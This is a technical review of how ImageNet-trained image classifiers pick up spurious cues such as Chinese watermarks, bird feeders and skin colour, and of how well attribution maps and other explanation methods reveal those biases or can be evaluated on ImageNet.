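A wider search with this method found 630 spurious features in 357 classes, almost twice as many features as Neuhaus and colleagues found. Yet it found none for 46 of the 100 classes in Spurious ImageNet, including "hummingbird", "koala" and "freight car". Neuhaus and colleagues attribute the longer list to weaker criteria. A majority of workers had to judge that the feature lay outside the object, but the search did not require evidence that the feature alone could trigger the class.

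The gaps also arise because single features often respond to nearly the same images, so five of them may cover only one or two cues. For "groom", four of the top five responded to very similar pictures, and the workers called three of these spurious and one core. Principal components must point in different directions, which makes such repetition less likely. When Neuhaus and colleagues applied their method to the network that Singla and Feizi had used, three of the top five "groom" components were spurious, responding to brides, ceiling lights, and trees or bushes. They also found the hummingbird feeder feature in that network, which the earlier search had missed. A class without an entry on either list may still have a spurious feature.

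### Finding watermarks by grouping maps

Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, looked for unusual cues by grouping attribution maps. The title refers to a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was reading its examiner's body language. The researchers computed the maps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the class score backwards through the network to the pixels. At each layer, it divides a unit's share of the score among the units that fed into it, according to how much each contributed.

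The grouping method, called SpRAy, works on one class at a time:

1. Make a map for every training image of the class.
2. Measure how similar the maps are to one another and put similar ones into groups.
3. Calculate how clearly the groups separate, using the scatter between groups and the scatter within them.
4. Have a person inspect the most distinct groups in the classes with the highest separation.

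Anders and colleagues applied this to VGG-16. In "garbage truck", one group of maps highlighted the same watermark in the lower left corner. "Carton" had two marks, Chinese characters across the middle and a small Latin-script watermark at the lower right. Other groups highlighted the heads of mannequins wearing stoles and a grey border around photographs of mountain bikes. "Laptop" had the clearest separation of any class, and many of its training images show the same computer-drawn lid with different patterns on it.

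A distinct group doesn't always reveal a suspicious cue. In "swimming trunks", the two most distinct groups contained ordinary pictures of trunks, and only the third pointed to bare upper bodies. Classes with low separation can also have suspicious cues, and Anders and colleagues found them in some of the 20 lowest-ranked classes. Bykov, Deb and colleagues (2022), in *DORA*, add that SpRAy takes a lot of human work and may miss marks that vary in shape or position.

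To test whether the marks affected predictions, Anders and colleagues pasted each one onto all validation images of 100 classes. The Chinese characters from "carton" clearly reduced accuracy, as did the cutting pattern from "jigsaw puzzle", though that pattern is arguably a defining feature of a jigsaw puzzle. The small watermark from "carton" had little effect, perhaps because cropping had removed it from most training images.

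The "garbage truck" watermark also had little effect, although the maps highlighted it. Either the maps exaggerated its importance, or it raised the "garbage truck" score, but not above the score of the correct class. Measuring that "garbage truck" score with and without the watermark would show which explanation is correct.

Anders and colleagues also tried to remove the network's reliance on the mark by training it further on images from other classes with the mark added, so that the mark no longer predicted one class. This clearly helped with the Chinese characters and the jigsaw pattern, without lowering accuracy on unmarked images.

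### Twenty networks and four kinds of writing

Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023), in *Mark My Words*, tested whether Chinese watermarks affect only "carton". They added seven random characters, in Chinese, Latin or Hindi script or Arabic numerals, to each of 998 ImageNet images. They ran 20 networks on the images and measured how well each class score separated the marked images from the unmarked ones. The measure is 0.5 if the mark makes no difference, 1 if the marked images always score higher and 0 if they always score lower.

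Chinese characters had by far the strongest effect. Besides "carton", they raised the scores for "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe", none of which has an obvious connection with Chinese writing. The other scripts most affected classes that normally contain text, such as "web site" and "book jacket", so their effect does not indicate a spurious feature.

In GoogLeNet, 285 of the 1,000 class scores were sensitive to Chinese characters. That count includes scores that consistently fell, and a score can rise in almost every image without becoming the highest, so a watermark can't necessarily trigger all 285 classes.

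*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* measured the effect on accuracy by introducing ImageNet-W, a copy of the validation set with a transparent Chinese watermark on every image. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. Bykov and colleagues report an average loss of 10.6% across networks, so ResNet-50 is an unusually bad case. The weaker response to the other scripts suggests that clutter alone isn't responsible, though any writing across a photograph might cause some errors. *SwordBench* uses the name ImageNet-W for a different set, with class names as watermarks. It adds the matching name to each training image to make models sensitive to the text, so its results are not evidence of a bias from ImageNet.

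Many developers reuse an ImageNet network by keeping its features and training a new last layer for their own task, and the sensitivity can carry over. Bykov and colleagues did this with DenseNet-161 and a dataset of 256 object types. When they left out the 0.5% of features that responded most to Chinese characters, the new class scores became much less sensitive to those characters. They could omit up to 10% of the features without a significant loss of accuracy.

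When a class has several cues, as "volleyball" does with its typical background and accompanying objects, removing one can make a network depend more on another. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, methods that reduced reliance on one cue increased reliance on others. The tests used ImageNet and UrbanCars, where both the background and a second object predict the type of car. A developer who corrects for watermarks should therefore also measure the effect of backgrounds, texture and accompanying objects before and after the correction.

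### People as a cue

Skin colour and clothing can also influence a prediction. In *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, Stock and Cisse (2017) examined what a ResNet-101 treats as a typical basketball photograph. They altered the pixels of each image in tiny steps designed to change the prediction. They called an image a prototype if the network still gave the right label after ten steps, and a criticism, meaning a poor example of the class for that network, if one step was enough to change the label.

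| Basketball images | Show at least one Black person | Show at least one white person |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 53% | 55% |
| Prototypes | 78% | 44% |
| Criticisms | about 20% | 90% |

Stock and Cisse also looked online for pairs of similar pictures in which skin colour was the main visible difference. The network labelled all the pictures of Black people "basketball" and gave the others different labels. These pairs are better evidence than the table, but the paper presents only a few, and the pictures in a pair may differ in other ways.

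Although the training images are balanced, the data could still be the cause, because Black people may appear more often in "basketball" than elsewhere in ImageNet. Stock and Cisse suggest this explanation, but they did not count the images to check it, and they say the cause is unclear. They also found that the network very often labelled pictures of Asian people dressed in red as "ping-pong ball" and pictures of street lamps against a blue sky as "traffic light".

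The methods that depend on maps may miss this kind of bias. Singla and Feizi warn that their method might not find signals such as gender or race, which have no clear location in the image. In *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022) split VGG-16's evidence for "basketball" into four parts, which they interpret as the court, the outfits, the faces and the ball. A response to faces is compatible with a bias but doesn't show that skin colour matters.

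### Influential patches outside the object

*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* measures reliance by deleting one of a transformer's 196 patches at a time and recording how far the probability of the correct class falls. It then calculates

index = largest fall outside the object's box / largest fall inside it

An index above 1 means that the most influential patch lies outside the box. The study compared three ViT-B/16 transformers. One was trained on labelled images in the usual way, while the other two, DINO and MAE, were first trained on images without labels. On 26,317 validation images that all three classified correctly, the average index was 0.64 for the ordinary transformer, 0.35 for DINO and 0.68 for MAE. Training can therefore change how much a network uses the surroundings, even with the same architecture.

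Some of the patches with high values contained watermarks. "Space bar", "puck" and "ping-pong ball" had the three highest averages in every transformer, between 2.56 and 4.99. But a high index doesn't always indicate a spurious feature. The box for "space bar" leaves out the rest of the keyboard, and nearly identical photographs are labeled "typewriter keyboard". A ping-pong ball may fill only one patch, so the network has little to use besides the table and the players.

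"Puck" appears to be a clear case of a network learning the wrong thing. Neuhaus and colleagues report that the network labeled all the hockey photographs in Spurious ImageNet that have no puck as "puck". They conclude that it never learned the puck itself, because the puck is tiny or invisible in the training images while the players fill the frame.

Deleting single patches works best for small cues such as watermarks. The index probably understates reliance on large surroundings such as an ice rink, because most of the rink stays visible when one patch is deleted.

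### Other training data

The evidence that ImageNet's photographs cause these errors is strongest when many separately trained networks make the same ones. Chinese watermarks affected nearly all of the 20 networks that Bykov and colleagues tested. On Spurious ImageNet, every network trained only on ImageNet scored between 0.63 and 0.88, including transformers that were not used to select that dataset's photographs. But the results on mannequin heads come from one VGG-16 and those on basketball from one ResNet-101, so they could partly reflect how those networks were trained.

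If the data are the cause, different data should change the result. The table gives some scores that Neuhaus and colleagues measured before applying SpuFix. "Full collection" means training on the larger ImageNet, with roughly 21,000 categories, and then on the usual 1,000.

| Network | Training data | ImageNet accuracy | Spurious ImageNet score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 84.8% | 0.803 |
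| ConvNeXt-L | full collection | 87.0% | 0.910 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet | 81.1% | 0.850 |
| ViT-B | full collection | 86.0% | 0.917 |
| EfficientNet-B5 | ImageNet | 83.8% | 0.829 |
| EfficientNet-B5 | ImageNet and JFT (300 million images) | 86.1% | 0.924 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.2% | 0.851 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet and a billion Instagram images | 81.2% | 0.850 |

The full collection has separate categories for flags, bird feeders and eucalyptus, so training on it rewards a network for distinguishing a feeder from a hummingbird. This probably explains much of the improvement, but the networks also became more accurate, and more accurate networks tend to score higher anyway. A small transformer called DeiT3-S scored slightly lower with the full collection (0.845) than without it (0.851). The ResNet-50 result also suggests that adding photographs isn't enough.

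Part of the benefit disappears when a network trained on more categories is trained further on only the 1,000 classes. ViT-B's score fell from 0.931 to 0.917 after this training. When "flag" is a possible answer, it can take most of the probability for a picture of a flag. Without it, "flagpole" may again be the closest answer. Some classes, including "flagpole" and "bakery", still scored as low as 0.5 after the further training, which is no better than chance.

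Training on larger datasets hasn't solved the watermark problem either. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* found that watermarks affect nearly every modern vision model, whatever its training set, architecture or form of supervision. Models trained mainly on other collections can't have acquired the problem only from ImageNet's cartons, but those collections may also contain watermarked photographs.

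## Do explanations reveal a bias that nobody suspected?

Attribution maps and similar explanations can help people confirm a bias they already suspect, and sometimes notice an obvious one. They are much less reliable when nobody knows what to look for. In the most direct test, people who had not been warned did not clearly reject a faulty network, whichever kind of explanation they saw. Most of this evidence comes from networks with planted faults, because researchers can tell whether someone has found a bias only if they know what it is.

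### Wolves in the snow

The best-known success is a demonstration by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) in *Why Should I Trust You?*, which introduced LIME. They picked 20 training photographs so that every wolf was in front of snow and no husky was. They then trained a simple classifier to tell the two animals apart, using features from an early layer of Google's Inception network. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever the picture had snow or a light area at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

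They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Eight were correct, but the classifier mislabeled a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. Twelve students suggested snow as a cue, and ten trusted the classifier. After they saw LIME maps for the same photographs, 25 mentioned snow and only three still trusted the classifier.

The maps probably helped, but no comparison group looked at the photographs a second time without them. The bias was also easy to find. Snow covers much of the picture, both mistakes pointed to it, and almost half the students had thought of it before they saw a map.

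Someone inspecting an ImageNet network can't count on having ten photographs that would reveal a bias. For text classifiers, Ribeiro and colleagues used a program to choose a varied set of examples to inspect, but they left doing the same for images to future work.

### Planting a tag, a stripe or a blur

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested what happens when the user doesn't know the cue. They trained small convolutional networks and ResNet-50s on three tasks: estimating age group from hand X-rays, grading arthritis in knee X-rays, and telling ten dog breeds apart. They added a small hospital tag, vertical stripes, or a blurred background to the training images of one class.

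They used a spurious score to check whether a network relied on the planted signal. They took images that lacked the signal and that the network did not assign to the affected class, then added the signal. The score was the percentage of these images that the network now assigned to that class. They classed a network as faulty if its score was above 85%, and as normal if its score was below 10% for every class and all three signals.

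They then compared pairs of attribution maps in three ways:

- **Known signal:** the faulty network's map for an image with the signal, against an ideal map that marks only the signal. High similarity is good.
- **Unknown signal:** the two networks' maps for an image without the signal. High similarity is bad, because a user who saw only such images would get no hint of the fault.
- **False alarm:** the two networks' maps for an image with the signal. High similarity is bad, because the normal network then appears to have the same fault.

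The table gives the results for dog breeds, measured by structural similarity. Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. Guided backpropagation modifies the gradient by discarding negative values at each layer on the way back to the pixels.

| Method | Tag: known | Tag: unknown | Tag: false alarm | Blur: known | Blur: unknown | Blur: false alarm |
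|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.73 |

When the tag was in the picture, the faulty network's maps marked it fairly well, but the normal network's maps marked it too. The normal network's maps had a similarity of 0.73 to 0.81 to the ideal tag-only map, and with the plain gradient their similarity was higher than the faulty network's (0.76 against 0.71). A mark on the tag is therefore poor evidence that a network relies on it. None of the methods marked the blur reliably.

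Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps give no warning when the tag is absent. The similarities of about 0.4 don't fully support this, since on the researchers' own scale the two networks' maps looked only weakly alike. Comparing the maps of two normal networks would show how much difference to expect. In practice, though, a user has only one network and no normal copy to compare it with.

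They also tested two other kinds of explanation. TCAV measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept that the user chooses and illustrates with example images. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, and it was less prone to false alarms than the maps, but it missed the blur. The scores for other concepts, such as wrist bones, did not reveal a fault. Influence functions rank training images by their estimated effect on the network's error for one test image. Tagged training images rose in the ranking for a faulty network, but to discover the bias, a user would have to choose a tagged test image and notice what the top images had in common.

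### With and without a warning

In the second part of the study, 200 people judged a dog-breed classifier, either with SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores or influential training images to help them, or with no explanation. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Adebayo and colleagues told one randomly chosen group, but not the other, about possible spurious signals. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend the network for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median ratings.

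| Explanation | Normal network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Faulty network, no warning | Faulty network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV scores rejected the faulty network. Without a warning, SmoothGrad and TCAV still had some effect, since the median rating was 3 for the faulty network and 4 for the normal one. A 3 is the middle of the scale, so these people were unsure about the faulty network and did not reject it. Those who saw influential training images gave both networks a 3.

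These results apply to ImageNet networks only by inference. Some of the dog photographs come from ImageNet, but the networks learned only ten breeds, and an artificial signal marked one breed. A bird feeder is easier to recognise than a blur, but it appears in only some of the hummingbird photographs. Attribution maps have also led people to unsuspected cues in ImageNet, such as the watermarks that Anders and colleagues found. But that search covered every training image of a class, while the participants here judged a network from a small selection of explanations.

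### A program in place of the person

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reached a more hopeful conclusion by having a program examine the explanations:

1. Train 100 networks that depend on a planted signal and 100 that do not, each from a different random start.
2. Produce explanations with 70 networks of each kind, and train a classifier to tell which kind of network an explanation came from.
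3. Test this classifier on new images with the remaining 30 networks of each kind.

The score is the classifier's accuracy, so 0.5 means that it found nothing useful. The word "divergence" comes from the theory behind the score. If the classifier were perfect, its average loss, measured in bits, would be

1 − *D*

where *D* is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. *D* is 0 when both kinds of network produce the same range of explanations and 1 when no explanation could come from both. In practice the classifiers were rarely good enough for this formula to hold, so Cardozo and colleagues used accuracy instead.

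The tests used simple computer-drawn shapes from two datasets, dSprites and 3dshapes. The signals were a small square in the corner, a stripe, and noise over the whole image. The table gives the range of scores over the three signals. Concept extraction uses a network's internal values to predict whether an image contains certain concepts.

| Explanation | dSprites | 3dshapes |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.72–0.83 | 0.99–1.00 |
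| Influential training images | 0.80–0.89 | 0.68–0.87 |
| Concept extraction | 0.71–0.74 | 0.57–0.72 |

On 3dshapes, the program could almost always identify a faulty network from its maps. It succeeded even with images that lacked the signal and belonged to an unaffected class, although Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in those maps that a person could use.

This result is compatible with that of Adebayo and colleagues. The program learned from the labelled explanations of 140 networks, half of which had the fault it was meant to detect. A person who inspects a single network has no such examples. To train a similar program for ImageNet, someone would first have to build many networks with a particular bias, so they would already have to suspect that bias. The maps therefore contain information about the fault, but an unprepared user may not be able to find it.

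Cardozo and colleagues also criticise the similarity measures in the earlier study. When they applied the known-signal measure to invented maps, a perfect map scored 1.000 and pure noise scored 0.965. Adebayo and colleagues report values close to zero for random images, so the scores evidently depend on how the maps are prepared. This is a reason for caution about the similarity scores, but it doesn't affect the ratings from the 200 participants.

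### Predicting wolves and foxes

Another way to test an explanation is to see whether it helps people predict what the classifier will do next. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, did this with 1,150 people recruited online. In each of three sessions, a participant studied five images with the classifier's answers and, in most groups, attribution maps. The participant then predicted its answers for seven new images without maps. Usefulness is

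accuracy of people who studied maps / accuracy of people who did not

averaged over the sessions, so a value above 1 means that the maps helped.

One task used a wolf classifier that relied on the background, as in the original demonstration. Another used an ordinary ResNet-50 and two ImageNet classes that it often confuses, the kit fox and the red fox. In both tasks the classifier misclassified about half the images, so recognising the animal was not enough to predict its output. The table gives accuracy in the last session and overall usefulness. The "unrelated map" marks eye-catching areas without using the classifier.

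| Map | Wolves: accuracy | Wolves: usefulness | Foxes: accuracy | Foxes: usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 1 | 58.8% | 1 |
| Unrelated map | 61.4% | 0.95 | 48.5% | 0.94 |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1% | 1.34 | 54.1% | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 78.1% | 1.22 | 55.1% | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0% | 1.20 | 61.4% | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 73.2% | 1.15 | 58.3% | 0.98 |
| Gradient | 73.3% | 1.06 | 58.2% | 1.00 |

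Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad clearly helped people work out the wolf classifier's rule. This is better evidence than the original demonstration, because each type of map was shown to different people, and some people saw no maps. No method helped with the foxes. In a third task, with two families of leaves, the plain gradient was among the most useful methods (1.13), although it had hardly helped with the wolves.

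The wolf task is also much easier than finding an unknown bias in ImageNet. It has two classes and one simple rule, and many of the pictures show the rule giving a wrong answer. The fox task is closer to normal use, since nobody had planted a bias in the ResNet-50.

### Accepting or rejecting a label

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation scores*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 people to decide whether a ResNet-34 had labelled a photograph correctly. Each person saw the photograph, the label and the network's confidence. Some also saw an attribution map, and others saw the three most similar training images from the predicted class.

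For ordinary ImageNet photographs, automatically accepting the network's labels above a certain confidence gave 80.8% accuracy. People who saw only the confidence reached 84.8%, and those with maps reached up to 88.8%. However, one of the three kinds of map came from a program that marks the most prominent object without using the classifier. This kind also raised accuracy by at least 6 points over the network alone, so the benefit need not come from information about the network. Maps may simply help people find the object they have to check.

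On a harder mixture that included photographs altered to deceive the network, people with Grad-CAM scored 72.6%, about the same as those who saw only the network's confidence (72.4%). Those who saw similar training images scored 76.1%. In a test with 11 machine-learning researchers, the averages were 68.0% with Grad-CAM and 76.7% with training images. Maps didn't help with dog breeds, where most people can't check the label themselves. On ordinary dog photographs, people with maps did worse than the network alone.

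This task doesn't test whether people can find a bias. If a network labels a hummingbird correctly because of the feeder, a participant scores a point by accepting the label, even without noticing the feeder.

Asking people to rate maps is an even less direct test of bias detection. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated whether a map gave enough information and whether they trusted the classification. A network with a hidden bias could get high ratings on both. *AttributionLab* (2023) calls this danger confirmation bias, in which people accept a map as correct because it marks the object.

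### Where the network responds, but not to what

Colin and colleagues suggest that maps failed on the foxes because they show *where* the important evidence is but not *what* it is. If a map marks the ears of both foxes, a person still doesn't know whether the ears' size, shape or colour matters.

The limitation arises because a map gives each place a single number. Suppose one network recognises goldfinches by their yellow colour and another by the pattern on their wings. If covering the bird lowers the goldfinch score by 5 points in both, their occlusion maps can be identical. Converting the photograph to greyscale would distinguish the networks, because only the first one's score would fall sharply. The blurred backgrounds in the study by Adebayo and colleagues pose the same problem. Even a perfect map would mark only the background, and most users would think of grass or trees before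 blur.

To test their explanation, Colin and colleagues measured how similar the marked regions of the two classes looked in each task. The more similar the regions were, the less the maps helped, and in the fox task they were very similar with every method. The correlation was strong, but it covered only three tasks, which also differed in other ways.

More recent methods try to add the missing information. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) splits the internal responses of an ImageNet ResNet-34 into concepts across 500 classes, and gives each concept a map and a name, such as "pointy ears". A name is easier to understand than a coloured patch, but someone still has to check that the network responds to the pointed shape and not to the fur on the ears.

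Users must also recognise that a cue is a problem. In *When more precision is worse*, Müller and Klausing (2026) asked 59 people to rate a simulated AI that judged whether a person near a railway track was in danger. Each explanation was a set of five other pictures that the AI supposedly treated as similar. Features the AI used stayed the same in all five pictures, while other features varied. An instruction video had warned participants that overly similar pictures could mean the AI would fail in new situations.

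Participants rated the AI higher when the person's distance from the track stayed the same (60.1 out of 100, against 48.5 when it varied), which makes sense because distance matters for safety. The background did not matter for safety, so a constant background should have lowered the ratings. The average rating was 55.0 with the same background and 53.6 with varied ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Only five of the 59 participants clearly preferred varied backgrounds. All the pictures came from one railway testing site, so the backgrounds may have been less noticeable than a change from snow to grass. Still, most participants did not object to the evidence in front of them.

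### Tracing a mistake to the training images

A map of a test photograph can't mark a cue that isn't there, even if its absence caused the mistake. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, look for the cue in the training images instead. They first calculate how a small change in each of the network's weights would affect its error on the test image, and do the same for a training image. The similarity of these two lists is

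*S* = cos(∇*L*(test), ∇*L*(training))

where *L* is the error and ∇*L* the list of its gradients. If *S* is high, further training on that training image would also reduce the error on the test image. They then compute how *S* changes with each pixel of the training image, which gives a map of the parts that matter for this particular prediction.

Bacha and George trained a ResNet-18 to tell sheep from cows, using sheep photographs with a red square in the corner. The model then mistook many sheep without the square for cows. For one such mistake, Grad-CAM marked mainly the sheep, which did not reveal the cause. The most influential training images showed sheep with the red square, and Bacha and George's new maps marked the square in those images. When they put the square on a larger share of the training images, the new maps gave it more weight.

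They also checked the maps on CIFAR-10 by training the network for one more step on a partly hidden training image. Keeping the 20% of pixels that the map ranked highest lowered the error on the test image by 0.078 on average, while keeping a random 20% raised it by 0.083. The advantage became too small to distinguish from chance once they kept 70% of the pixels.

This method is promising for finding unsuspected cues because the test image does not have to contain the cue. The scores of Cardozo and colleagues support this, since influential training images worked best for images of the affected class that lacked the signal. But Bacha and George planted the red square themselves and did not test whether an uninformed person would notice it. For a network trained on all of ImageNet, a full search would also have to compare each mistake with more than a million training images.

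*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth et al., 2026) also starts from mistakes but doesn't need the training images. The method splits a network's internal responses into candidate concepts and uses gradients to find which changes to them would correct the network's errors on a separate set of labelled images. If strengthening a concept would help the network recognise hummingbirds it has missed, and weakening it would stop false "hummingbird" answers, the concept may be a spurious feature such as a feeder. The method doesn't require a list of suspected biases, but it needs images on which the bias causes errors, and ImageNet's validation set may contain few of these.

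## Can ImageNet show which explanation method is best?

ImageNet can show that some explanation methods don't work, but it can't show which method is best. Nobody has a list of the cues a network uses on ImageNet photographs, so researchers score the methods' maps against substitutes for the right answer. ImageNet's regularities distort these scores, and a method that scores well on one measure may do badly on another.

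### Overlap with the object

The simplest scores reward a map for marking the labelled object. One is the share of the map's values that fall inside the object's mask. Another keeps only the pixels above some threshold and compares the marked area with the mask or box:

intersection over union = area in both / area in either

The overlap score is 1 if the two areas match perfectly and 0 if they don't overlap. The pointing game uses only the map's highest-valued pixel and measures how often it lies on the object.

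Intersection over union depends heavily on the threshold. Aksoy (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, compared seven methods on skin images and found that the choice of threshold alone could reverse their ranking. Aksoy recommends combining the results for all thresholds.

A more serious problem is that all these scores assume the network uses the object. Suppose a network gives a goldfinch score of 10 to a photograph of a goldfinch at a feeder, with 6 points coming from the feeder and 4 from the bird. If the photograph is divided into ten equal squares, the bird fills four, the feeder fills two, and the other four contribute nothing to the score.

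| | Truthful map | Misleading map |
|---|---|---|
| Value of each feeder square | 3 | 1 |
| Value of each bird square | 1 | 2 |
| Share of the map on the bird | 40% | 80% |
| Pointing game | miss | hit |
| Intersection over union at the best threshold | 0.67 | 1 |

The misleading map scores best on every measure, even though it gives the feeder 2 points instead of 6. So overlap can test a method only on a network already known to ignore the background, and ImageNet networks don't meet that condition.

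*Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (Choe, Oh and colleagues, 2020) shows that even a perfect classifier may be unable to outline an object. Many photographs of ducks show water but not the duck's feet, so a patch of water can be better evidence for "duck" than a patch showing feet. If a map scores every patch by how strong its evidence is, any threshold low enough to include the feet will also include the water.

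### A blob in the middle of the picture

Choe and colleagues studied programs that learn to locate objects from image labels alone. For comparison, they included a method that always marks the same round blob in the centre of the picture, using neither the network nor the photograph.

*Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020), the extended version of the study, scores a map on ImageNet by drawing boxes around the areas above a threshold and checking whether a box overlaps the true one enough. It uses the best threshold for each method and averages the results for three minimum levels of intersection over union (0.3, 0.5 and 0.7). The blob scored 48.9%. CAM, the predecessor of Grad-CAM, averaged 62.4% over three networks, and none of six later methods beat it by more than 0.2 points on average. A simple network that learned from boxes on ten images per class reached 65.6%.

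A localisation score of 60% on ImageNet means much less than it seems to, because a centred blob scores 49% without any information about the network. The blob does so well because photographers tend to centre large objects.

The pointing game is even easier. In *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues tested 13 attribution methods on eight networks, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs with masks. They counted a hit if the pixel with the highest attribution fell inside a box drawn around the mask. The boxes covered 59% of the picture on average, so a random point scored 0.61. On ResNet-50, eight of the eleven methods that apply to it scored at least 0.92, which leaves little room to tell them apart.

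The share of each map that fell inside the object's exact mask was more informative. A random map scored 0.18, and no method exceeded 0.60. Grad-CAM had a perfect pointing score on the transformer Swin-B, but only 51% of its map lay on the object. Nishankar and colleagues prefer the mask-based score for measuring localisation. It avoids the ceiling effect, but the misleading goldfinch map would still score higher than the faithful one.

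### Deleting and inserting pixels

Deletion and insertion scores test a map against the network's output, not against the object:

1. Rank the pixels from the highest map value to the lowest.
2. For deletion, replace the pixels with filler in that order, a few at a time, and record the class probability after each step.
3. For insertion, start with an image made only of filler and reveal the pixels in the same order.
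4. Calculate the area under each curve.

A good map should make the deletion curve fall quickly and the insertion curve rise quickly. In the goldfinch example, deleting the truthful map's two highest-ranked squares lowers the class score from 10 to 4. Deleting the misleading map's top two lowers it only to 8, so the truthful map now correctly scores better.

However, a convolutional network may react to the filler itself. *Learn to Rank* (2026) tests each method on ImageNet with three fillers (black, the average colour and a blurred copy of the image) and also averages the curves over all three. Averaging makes the result depend less on any one filler, but it can't remove an error that all three cause.

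Another problem is that insertion and deletion can favor different maps when the background repeats the object's evidence. Suppose a classifier's goldfinch score is 10 for a whole photograph, 6 with only the plumage visible and 3 with only the feeder visible. Hiding the plumage lowers the score only to 9, because the bird's head and the feeder are still visible, while hiding the feeder lowers it to 7. A map that ranks the plumage first therefore starts better on insertion but worse on deletion than a map that ranks the feeder first.

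Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that such reversals are possible between any two of three common criteria. Two of them, known as comprehensiveness and sufficiency, measure how much the output falls when the selected features are missing and when only those features remain. The third, infidelity, compares the change that a map predicts with the change that occurs:

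infidelity = average of (predicted change − observed change)²

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the word "faithful" doesn't specify which comparisons should count, so a researcher has to justify the choice by the purpose of the explanation. Someone who wants to know whether the network will recognise goldfinches away from feeders should care most about how it classifies images when the feeder is missing.

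Some removal scores have a more basic flaw, because a map can do well on them without explaining anything. Average Drop multiplies the photograph by the map and measures how much of the class probability is lost. A map with the value 1 everywhere leaves the photograph unchanged and gets a perfect score. Domeniconi and colleagues also tried a map with the value 0.5 at every pixel except two, which only darkens the photograph. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, it did about as well as real methods.

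ROAD, a score from 2022, detected these empty maps. It fills removed pixels with a blend of their surroundings and compares the class probability after removing the lowest-ranked pixels with that after removing the highest-ranked ones. The score depends only on the order of the pixels, so it stayed at 0.71 when Domeniconi and colleagues raised all the values in one map to the power of 1/8, which made the map much more diffuse.

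### Removing pixels and retraining

In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed another way to deal with unfamiliar filler. Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), replaces the highest-ranked pixels in every training and test image with filler, then trains a new network and measures its accuracy. The new network has seen the filler during training, so a loss of accuracy should reflect lost information. On ImageNet and other large image collections, many popular explanation methods did no better than a random ranking of the pixels.

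ImageNet's backgrounds make this result hard to interpret. Suppose a network uses only the bird to recognise goldfinches, and a method marks the bird perfectly. ROAR removes the birds, but the new network can learn to recognise goldfinches by their feeders and remain fairly accurate. The correct map then gets a poor score, although the original network never used the feeder. The outline of the removed region can also reveal what the object was.

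ROAR therefore measures how much information about the label the remaining pixels contain, not which cues the original network used.

### Randomising the weights

An explanation should change if the network changes. Adebayo and colleagues introduced a check based on this idea in 2018. They replaced the learned weights of ImageNet networks with random numbers, layer by layer from the last to the first, and compared the explanation maps before and after. Maps from guided backpropagation hardly changed, so they can't have shown much of what the network had learned. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the check.

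This check can also be affected by how ImageNet photographs are composed, since many show one sharp object against a plain or blurred background. The object's edges may produce high values whether the weights are trained or random, especially if the method multiplies its result by the photograph. Yona and Greenfeld argued in 2021 that the choice of task had confounded the original results. When a picture contains little besides the object, two maps can look alike through no fault of the method.

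Binder and colleagues raised two further objections in 2023. First, randomising only the later layers leaves the earlier features intact, and strong features tend to stay influential, so a sound method's maps should stay somewhat similar. Second, a map of pure noise passes the test easily because it is different every time. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), a comparison on satellite images, shows the same weakness in a related score, which is higher when maps change with the class being explained. Random maps ranked first on this score, with an average of 0.97.

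The check is still useful for rejecting methods whose maps barely depend on the network. But it can't rank the methods that pass, because a method whose maps change more isn't necessarily more accurate.

### Using a map to measure reliance

Some studies assume that a map is correct and use it to compare networks. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, trained networks with different learning rates, which determine how far each training step changes the weights. They made maps with integrated gradients, used a program called DeepLabV3 to find the background, and calculated

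background share = attribution on the background / attribution on the whole image

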